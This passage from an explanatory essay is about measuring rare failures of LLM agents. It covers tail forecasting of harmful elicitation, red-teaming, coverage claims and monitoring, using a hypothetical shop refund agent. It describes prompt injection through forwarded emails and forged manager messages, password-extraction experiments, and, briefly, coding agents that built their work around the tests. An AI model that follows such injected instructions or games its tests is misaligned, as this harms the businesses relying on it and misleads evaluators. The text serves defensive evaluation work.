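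On this scale, a straight line means that −log p shrinks by the same proportion each time n grows tenfold. In the example below, it shrinks by a quarter. For simplicity, the line passes through two measured points instead of ten.

| One query in | −log₁₀ p | Elicitation probability of at least | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.01% | test |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% | test |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.56% | forecast |
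| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2.1% | forecast |

If the testers had taken only one reply to each of the 1,000 queries, they would almost certainly have seen no failure. Yet according to the forecast, the riskiest of 100,000 queries will probably cause a failure about once in 50 attempts. Small probabilities can also add up even when no query is especially risky. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

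### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. In most experiments, they measured how likely each query was to elicit one specific sentence containing harmful information, a probability they could calculate without sampling any replies. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

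The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the true value 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method, and underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates.

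A more realistic experiment sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. In some cases, no test query produced the keyword more than half the time, but at least one query in the larger set did. The forecast predicted this in 75% of those cases. The larger sets were at most about 1,000 times the size of the test, so a forecast for billions of requests assumes that the line stays straight well beyond the range the experiment covered.

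Sampling whole replies takes a lot of compute when failures are rare. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave one reply to each, choosing the most likely word at every step. When it gave 10,000 varied replies to each, it answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once.

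To reduce the number of runs, Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activity to make harmful replies more common. They sample from this unsafe version and multiply each harmful reply by a weight:

weight = probability of the reply from the original model ÷ its probability from the unsafe version.

Suppose the unsafe version gives harmful replies in 100 of 500 runs, and each of those replies is 1,000 times less likely from the original model. The original model's estimated rate of harmful replies is then 100 × 0.001 ÷ 500, or 1 in 5,000. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer runs than direct sampling for similar accuracy. It requires access to the model's weights, which a shop using a commercial model over the internet doesn't have.

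### When the test misses the riskiest kind of request

Jones and colleagues assume that queries in use come from the same distribution as those in the test, and leave the effect of a shift to later work. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the forecast also needs the tail to keep following a straight line and the test to include the kinds of query that turn out to be riskiest. A small test can miss a rare kind of query even when its queries are drawn from the same distribution as those in use.

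Suppose one request in 50,000 contains an invoice in a format that always makes the agent pay it. A random test of 1,000 requests has a 98% chance of containing no such invoice, so its results would usually reflect only the other requests. Ten million requests would contain about 200.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on toxic messages from real users in WildChat, measuring the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose for its large error, the forecast was about 60 times too low, even though the larger set was only eight times the size of the test.

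Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high than too low. This may be because they generated the queries for each topic from a single set of instructions, which probably made the queries more alike than messages from real users. Angell and colleagues report accurate forecasts for unseen queries, but they split 7,725 paraphrases of 309 requests at random into two sets, so both would contain paraphrases of the same requests. The unseen queries were therefore less likely to produce surprises.

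The forecast gets worse when test requests differ from those in real use. Schwarzer and Niekum told a model to keep a password secret and tried to extract it with several kinds of prompt. When the test contained only the mildest kind and the larger set contained the others, the squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. They also prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount in the far tail. A shop therefore can't rely on the forecast just because its test requests broadly resemble real ones.

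Even rewording a request can change how often a model responds harmfully. Angell and colleagues estimated that Qwen2.5-7B would respond harmfully to one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes 0.02% of the time and to a paraphrase of it 45% of the time.

Schwarzer and Niekum train the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. In the password experiment, this reduced the squared error of the forecasts about 60-fold. On the toxic messages, a gentler version that barely changed the model reduced it about threefold. The trained models had at most 8 billion parameters. The training also needs a large set of inputs like those the model will receive in use, which a shop may not have before launch.

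Other methods make rare failures easier to measure, but their inputs may not represent real use. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) searches in stages for prompts that cause extremely long or repetitive replies. Suppose one prompt in ten produces a reply of over 1,000 words. The program draws more prompts of that kind and finds that one in ten of them produces over 5,000 words. It then draws more prompts that pass 5,000 words and finds that one in ten of those produces over 20,000. The probability of a reply of over 20,000 words is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. The method can estimate such probabilities with as few as 200 runs. However, it builds the prompts from random numbers, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in use.

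*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) concentrates its tests on inputs that are likely to cause errors and then reweights the results. For models with error rates of roughly 0.1% to 0.01%, its estimates have a relative standard error of about 1%. This precision applies only to the tasks in the test.

### Why testing can't establish very low failure rates

Engineers of safety-critical software faced the same problem long before language models. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or more than 1.1 million years, before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still expect to wait 114 years to see one failure.

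Testers could instead fix faults as they find them and extrapolate the drop in the failure rate. In one experimental program, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 fixes, but Butler and Finelli calculate that finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

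Redundancy doesn't avoid the problem either. Suppose the shop adds a second model to check every refund, and each model misses one bad refund in 1,000. If they fail independently, both will miss only one in a million. But a misleading email that fools one model may well fool the other. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which 27 separately written versions of a program processed a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Checking the one-in-a-million rate directly would take about 3 million bad refund requests, with at least one model catching each of them.

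Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by asking what a person should believe after a clean test. For someone who starts with no information about the failure rate, and has seen t₀ hours without a failure,

chance of another t hours without a failure = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next 1,000. If testers want an even chance of a million hours without failure but can test for only 1,000, they must have good reason to believe the system is that reliable before the test starts.

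The argument is weaker for language models in one respect, because testers can run many copies at once and don't have to wait for real customers. Butler and Finelli accept that tests can establish very high reliability for a system that receives inputs rarely but can process them quickly. If a test run costs one cent, the 3 million clean runs needed for a bound of one in a million cost $30,000. A bound of one in a billion would cost $30 million, and it would apply only to the tested version and mix of requests.

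Much of the work also has to be repeated after a fix. Littlewood and Strigini note that the fix can introduce a new fault, and that only a long period without failures can give confidence that it hasn't. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest". The safety standard IEC 61508 still recommends statistical testing, but according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it acknowledges that extremely high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

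### Support from design and monitoring

A system's design or its developer's record could give good reasons for confidence before a test. Littlewood and Strigini find that a record adds less than people might expect. If a development method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the chance of failure is still one in 12. Combining such a record with a long failure-free test gives more confidence than either alone, but they don't consider the improvement dramatic.

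Design can add more when it makes a claim simple enough to check without statistics. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, argue that mathematical verification is practical only for systems designed for it, and that reliability analysis requires a system with few interacting parts. A cap in the payment software on the total refunded per order is simple enough to check this way.

Littlewood and Strigini caution that a proof applies to a formal description of a system, which may not match the real one. For example, the cap could fail if the database lists one order twice. The cap also doesn't stop the agent from paying smaller refunds to customers who don't deserve them, so the shop still needs tests to estimate how often that happens.

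Monitoring after release provides evidence from the requests customers send. If the shop handles 10,000 requests a day and finds no failure in 300 days, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one in a million on the failure rate for that period. This assumes the monitor catches every failure, and if it catches only half, the bound doubles to two in a million.

Jones and colleagues also suggest monitoring the highest elicitation probability, which could reveal that a model is nearing a failure before one occurs. The developer could also update the forecast as new requests arrive, making it less vulnerable to a shift in what users ask. But monitoring exposes customers to whatever failures remain, so it is better suited to harm the shop may be able to reverse, such as a mistaken refund, than to harm it can't, such as emailing one customer's address to another.

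## What a claim of coverage must state

A supplier might tell a shop that its refund agent passed 2,124 tests without paying a single forbidden refund. The shop can't tell from that figure whether any of the test customers wrote in Hindi, or whether the supplier has changed the model since. A coverage claim supplies these facts. It states which conditions the testers covered, how often, and what failure rate the results rule out there. A full claim has seven parts:

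1. the conditions included, as a list of factors and their levels;
2. the conditions left out, with a reason for each;
3. the strength of combination, such as all two-way or all three-way combinations;
4. the number of runs per configuration, and whether they used different requests or repeated the same one;
5. the upper bound on the failure rate, and the mix of conditions it applies to;
6. the version of the model and harness, including instructions, tools and permissions;
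7. the changes that make the claim lapse.

The claim must also define a failure and explain how the testers detected it. *OmniStepBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran 42 models on agent tasks in a single harness and used a language model to score many of the results. An audit found that this judge had given credit unsupported by the record of the run in 143 cases, about 1.6% of the 9,218 runs. That error rate hardly matters when comparing a model that scores 60% with one that scores 80%, but it is too high to support a claimed failure rate of one in 1,000.

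A claim of coverage should give results by condition. On the same benchmark, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score on single-step text tasks (99.2%), but it scored 53.2% on tasks that combined pictures with tools, where GPT-6 Astra scored 67.6%. A buyer who saw only an overall average would not know which of these figures applied to its product.

Testers can sometimes use an experiment to justify leaving out a condition. Lanus and Freeman describe one method in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, which is to train a model without a particular combination of conditions and check whether it does worse on that combination. For a system that finds aircraft in satellite pictures, the hour of day affected both false alarms and missed aircraft, while the camera's maximum angle affected neither. A shop that uses a commercial model can't retrain it, but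 it can run a small matched comparison before dropping a factor. If nobody has run one, the reason given for the omission should be "not tested".

### The list of conditions for an automated car

Makers of automated cars write a similar list of the conditions in which a vehicle may drive itself. This list, called an operational design domain, might allow driving only on mapped roads in one city, in daylight, below 60 km/h and without heavy rain. When the conditions no longer hold, the vehicle has to stop safely or hand over to a person. Testers therefore have a fixed set of conditions to cover.

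Even a narrow domain contains far more configurations than anyone can test. In *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2018) simulated one street with parked cars and a jaywalking pedestrian. They varied 16 things, including the cars' colours, the pedestrian's clothes and speed, and whether there was fog. With speed and positions divided into four levels each, the scene had about 31 billion configurations. A covering array of 47 simulations included all 2,562 two-way combinations.

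The array was the starting point for a guided search. In one of the array's tests, the vision system failed to detect a white car ahead, but the vehicle steered round it. The search kept the colours and car models the same, adjusted speed and positions, and turned this kind of near miss into a collision. With 200 simulations in total, the array followed by the search came closer on average to the boundary between a collision and a miss than random testing did. The tests used a simple simulated vehicle with only a camera, so the result supports combining the methods but doesn't measure how safe real cars are.

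A list of permitted conditions is harder to write for a general-purpose model. Lanus and Freeman point out that testing needs bounded uses, while a main reason to use AI is that it can cope with conditions nobody listed. A developer that allowed only listed uses would forbid much of what its customers pay for. In the European Union's code of practice for these models, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* instead asks developers to consider the software around a model "as reasonably foreseeable". This widens what developers have to consider, but people can still use the model in unforeseen ways.

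The analogy works better for the shop. Its harness can count messages, detect most languages and refuse attachments, so the shop can pass conversations outside its list to staff. But the harness can't reliably detect hidden instructions in a forwarded email. Customers, unlike rain, can also adapt to the limits. Someone who learns that long conversations go to staff can start a new one every ten messages. A written domain is therefore useful for conditions that software can check and users can't easily disguise. For other conditions, the list records what the testers covered but doesn't limit what the agent will encounter.

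### NIST's pilot with three layers of testing

NIST tried a broader kind of evaluation in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) pilot. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), reports that five organisations submitted seven applications. The tasks were to discuss a television series without spoilers, plan meals around dietary restrictions, and plan trips. NIST tested the applications in three layers: scripted prompts, a red team that tried to make the applications break their rules, and a field test in which people used them for ordinary purposes. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, by Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), reports that the red teaming was open to any adult living in the United States and that 457 people enrolled.

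Annotators then answered questions about each conversation, such as whether the information was out of date. The table shows their average ratings for three of the applications, on a scale from 0 (lowest risk) to 10. The averages are calculated from NIST's (2025) published figures for only the five questions that annotators answered in every layer.

| Application | Scripted prompts | Red team | Field test |
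|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.7 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| TV guide | 2.3 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| Meal planner | 6.3 | 3.4 | 2.8 |

The trip planner looked safer with scripted prompts than in the field, while the meal planner looked much riskier, so no single correction would convert one layer's score into another's. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) offers three possible reasons for the meal planner's result. Users may have missed problems that annotators noticed, the application may handle scripted single prompts badly, or the prompts may not have resembled real use.

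The first reason can't explain the gap in the table, because annotators rated the conversations in both layers. The third reason looks plausible. Seven of the eight scripted prompts for the meal planner asked how to make hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, with variations such as a nut allergy or a $50 budget. The eighth asked whether the ingredients should include cheese. Greenberg and colleagues also warn that the high ratings come from small samples. A coverage claim next to the score would have made the narrow range of prompts and the small samples obvious.

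NIST's overall score for each application also includes further questions and the testers' opinions. It uses the result from the riskiest of the three layers, so a good result in one can't offset a bad result in another. The scores have no margins of error, and Greenberg and colleagues say that nobody should use them to rank models. Mark Przybocki, who heads the NIST division responsible, says in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that "a single number to characterize the level of performance is often insufficient". The programme doesn't certify products.

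### Guidance from the institutes and duties in the EU

In July 2026, the Singapore AI Safety Institute published guidance on testing systems, following a discussion among the directors of the international network of AI institutes. The institute advises evaluators to access a system the way its users do, reproduce its memory and tools, and keep tests away from live services. For coverage, it advises them to map all the relevant categories and variations, then choose test cases from each. A tester could follow that advice by including some Hindi requests and some refund requests but no refund request in Hindi, so a claim of coverage still has to state the strength of combination. The institute also lists comparing results across deployments as an unsolved problem and calls for shared reporting standards.

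The EU code, which CSET says was released on 10 July 2025, imposes more specific duties, but only on companies that choose to sign it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, following the code isn't conclusive evidence that a company complies with the EU's AI Act. The safety chapter applies to the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed it would cover only about five to 15 companies.

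Signatories commit to a full risk assessment before they release a model. They also run lighter evaluations at trigger points, which they choose and justify themselves. A trigger can be a date, an amount of training, wider user access, or a new ability to act, such as an added tool. After release, they monitor the model and broaden the assessment if the results or a serious incident warrant it. These duties resemble the last part of a coverage claim because they connect an evaluation to the changes that could make it outdated.

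The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) also summarises an appendix to the code, which requires the methods used to draw out a model's abilities to match both its expected use and the abilities of people who might misuse it. Developers can do this by adapting the tools, the scaffolding or the computing time. A signatory that expects customers to build agents therefore can't rely only on a bare model's answers.

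None of this requires the shop to test its refund agent, because the chapter covers model developers. The shop may still benefit from another part of the code, under which signatories give relevant documentation to companies that build on their models.

### A full claim for the refund agent

Suppose the shop has used its agent for a year and wants to switch to a new model. It has settled on one tool set and the full refund policy, so those no longer vary. It adds a factor the earlier list left out, the amount requested, and limits conversations to 40 turns so that the top level for length has an upper bound. All the results below are hypothetical.

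| Part | What the shop states |
|---|---|
| Failure | The agent pays or promises a refund that the policy forbids. Code checks the payments, and people read the conversations for promises. |
| Version | Model version of 1 September; harness 4.2; look-up, refund and email tools; full policy; payment software limits refunds to 100 per order |
| Conditions included | Language (English, Spanish, Hindi, Arabic); turns (1, 2–10, 11–40); document (none, shop policy, outside text); manner (calm, insistent); amount requested (up to 80, 81–100, above 100) |
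| Conditions left out | Other languages, longer conversations and pictures, because the harness passes them to staff; messages that mix languages, because nobody tested them |
| Strength | All 261 three-way combinations, in 36 of the 216 configurations |
| Runs | 59 different requests per tested configuration, 2,124 in total |
| Array result | No failures; 95% upper bound of 5% for any one tested configuration and 0.14% for their average |
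| Red team | Two outside testers and an automated attacker; 34 techniques, at least 50 attempts each; no successes against this version |
| Replayed traffic | 6 failures in 6,000 replies (0.1%; 95% interval 0.04% to 0.22%) |
| Lapses | On any change to the version; if more than 5% of a week's conversations fall outside the included conditions; after six months |

The bound of 5% applies to one configuration at a time. To be 95% confident that all 36 are within it, the shop would need about 128 clean runs in each. The 0.14% applies to an even mix of the 36, not the mix its customers create. The replay uses the customers' mix, but its failure rate is per reply, while the array's is per conversation. If failures were independent, a rate of 0.1% per reply would mean that about 0.4% of conversations with four replies contain a failure. The shop should report the three results separately, because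 averaging them would produce a number with no clear meaning.

The order of the tests matters too. An earlier round of red-teaming found two techniques that worked, and the shop changed the harness to stop them. Because this made a new version, the shop then ran the array and the replay before repeating the attacks. It could also follow Tuncali and colleagues by having the red team start its last session from the array tests in which the agent came closest to paying.

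The claim should also state who the red teamers were. Kennedy and colleagues discuss the criticisms that in-house teams are often too uniform or favour the developer's categories of harm, and that general lists of risks don't fit particular settings. A team without an Arabic speaker could try all 34 techniques and still barely test Arabic, one of the shop's four languages.

Each method misses failures that another can find:

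| Example of a failure | Covering array | Red team | Replayed traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent promises 30% of forbidden refunds when a long Hindi conversation concerns more than 100 | Finds it | Finds it only by trying that combination | Finds it if such conversations are common |
| A forged message from the shop's manager persuades the agent | Misses it | Likely to find it | Misses it unless customers have tried it |
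| Agent misreads amounts in messages that mix Hindi and English | Misses it | May miss it | Likely to find it if common |
| Failure needs a particular language, length, document and manner together | Contains half of these 72 combinations | May miss it | Finds it if common |
| Agent keeps a bad promise that it made itself one turn earlier | Finds it if common in a tested configuration | May find it | Misses it if each replay stops after one reply |

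All three would probably miss a fault that affects one conversation in 100,000, as well as any failure that the scorers don't recognise. For example, if the code checks each payment against the limit but never adds up two payments for the same order, an agent that refunds an order twice passes every test.

### Cost, private data and lists that become targets

Running 2,124 conversations may be cheap, but reading them at two minutes each takes about 71 hours. A shop that repeats this for each monthly update of its agent would spend about 850 hours a year. If it has 10,000 conversations a year and 0.4% of them lead to a forbidden refund, it loses at most 4,000 a year, because each refund is limited to 100. In that case the cost objection is right, and the shop should test less.

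The shop could keep the array, though, and claim a weaker bound. Ten runs in each of the 36 configurations would take 12 hours to read, and would give the shop a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens in 26% of runs in one configuration. The Singapore institute likewise advises evaluators with few resources to start with a small, focused sample. A larger test makes more sense for failures that money can't easily repair, such as a leaked address.

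The replay also raises a privacy problem, because it uses customers' own messages. The Singapore institute recommends collecting as little data as possible and anonymising them early. But careless anonymising can change the test. If the shop replaces every Hindi name with "CUSTOMER", it will miss a fault in how the order database displays Hindi names. Using invented Hindi names instead would protect customers and keep the fault visible. The shop can publish its list of conditions and its counts without publishing any conversations. Outsiders then have to trust the counts, unless an independent evaluator can inspect the records under a confidentiality agreement.

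If the list of 36 tested configurations is published, a supplier might also tune its agent to them, much as the coding agents described earlier built their work around the tests they could run. Greenberg and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less useful once people optimise for it. The shop can guard against such tuning by publishing the factors but keeping the requests secret, writing new requests for each version, and running a random sample of the 180 configurations outside the array.

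A supplier could also reach full coverage by shortening the list of conditions to be tested. If most failures occur in Hindi, dropping Hindi improves both the coverage and the failure rate. Readers couldn't detect the omission from those figures, but they would easily see it if the claim had to name the conditions left out. The buyer should therefore choose the factors, or at least compare them with its own traffic.

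### Wider testing or tighter limits

Some engineers would put the effort into permissions and monitoring instead. A limit on permissions works even for inputs that nobody tested. If the email tool can send messages only to the address on the order, the agent can't send a customer's details to a stranger's address, no matter how persuasive the request is or what language it's in. To prevent harm it can't reverse, the shop should restrict what the agent can do before adding more rows to an array.

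The shop still needs to test an agent with limited authority, because an address on an order may be wrong. Tight limits also make the agent less useful, since barring it from paying any refunds prevents forbidden refunds but also blocks legitimate ones. The shop needs an estimate of the failure rate to decide how much authority to give the agent.

An advantage of monitoring is that it uses real requests, including those outside any list. Lanus and Freeman propose using coverage after release too, to check whether a system has entered conditions that its training or testing didn't include. They report that a model trained to recognise aircraft in pictures of Southern California did worse on pictures of Northern California, but a model trained on the northern pictures did not do worse on the southern ones. The northern pictures contained a larger share of the southern pictures' two-way combinations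 than the southern pictures did of the northern ones. A shop that expands into a new country could similarly compare its new conversations with its old tests before trusting the old result.

Someone still has to decide which events should trigger an alarm. The Singapore institute suggests using tests before release to set these triggers and to build a set of cases to rerun after each change. For the refund agent, a sensible plan would be to restrict irreversible actions first, use the array to find common failures before release, and then monitor live conversations. The shop would add four-way combinations only if monitoring or the red team found failures that the three-way tests had missed.
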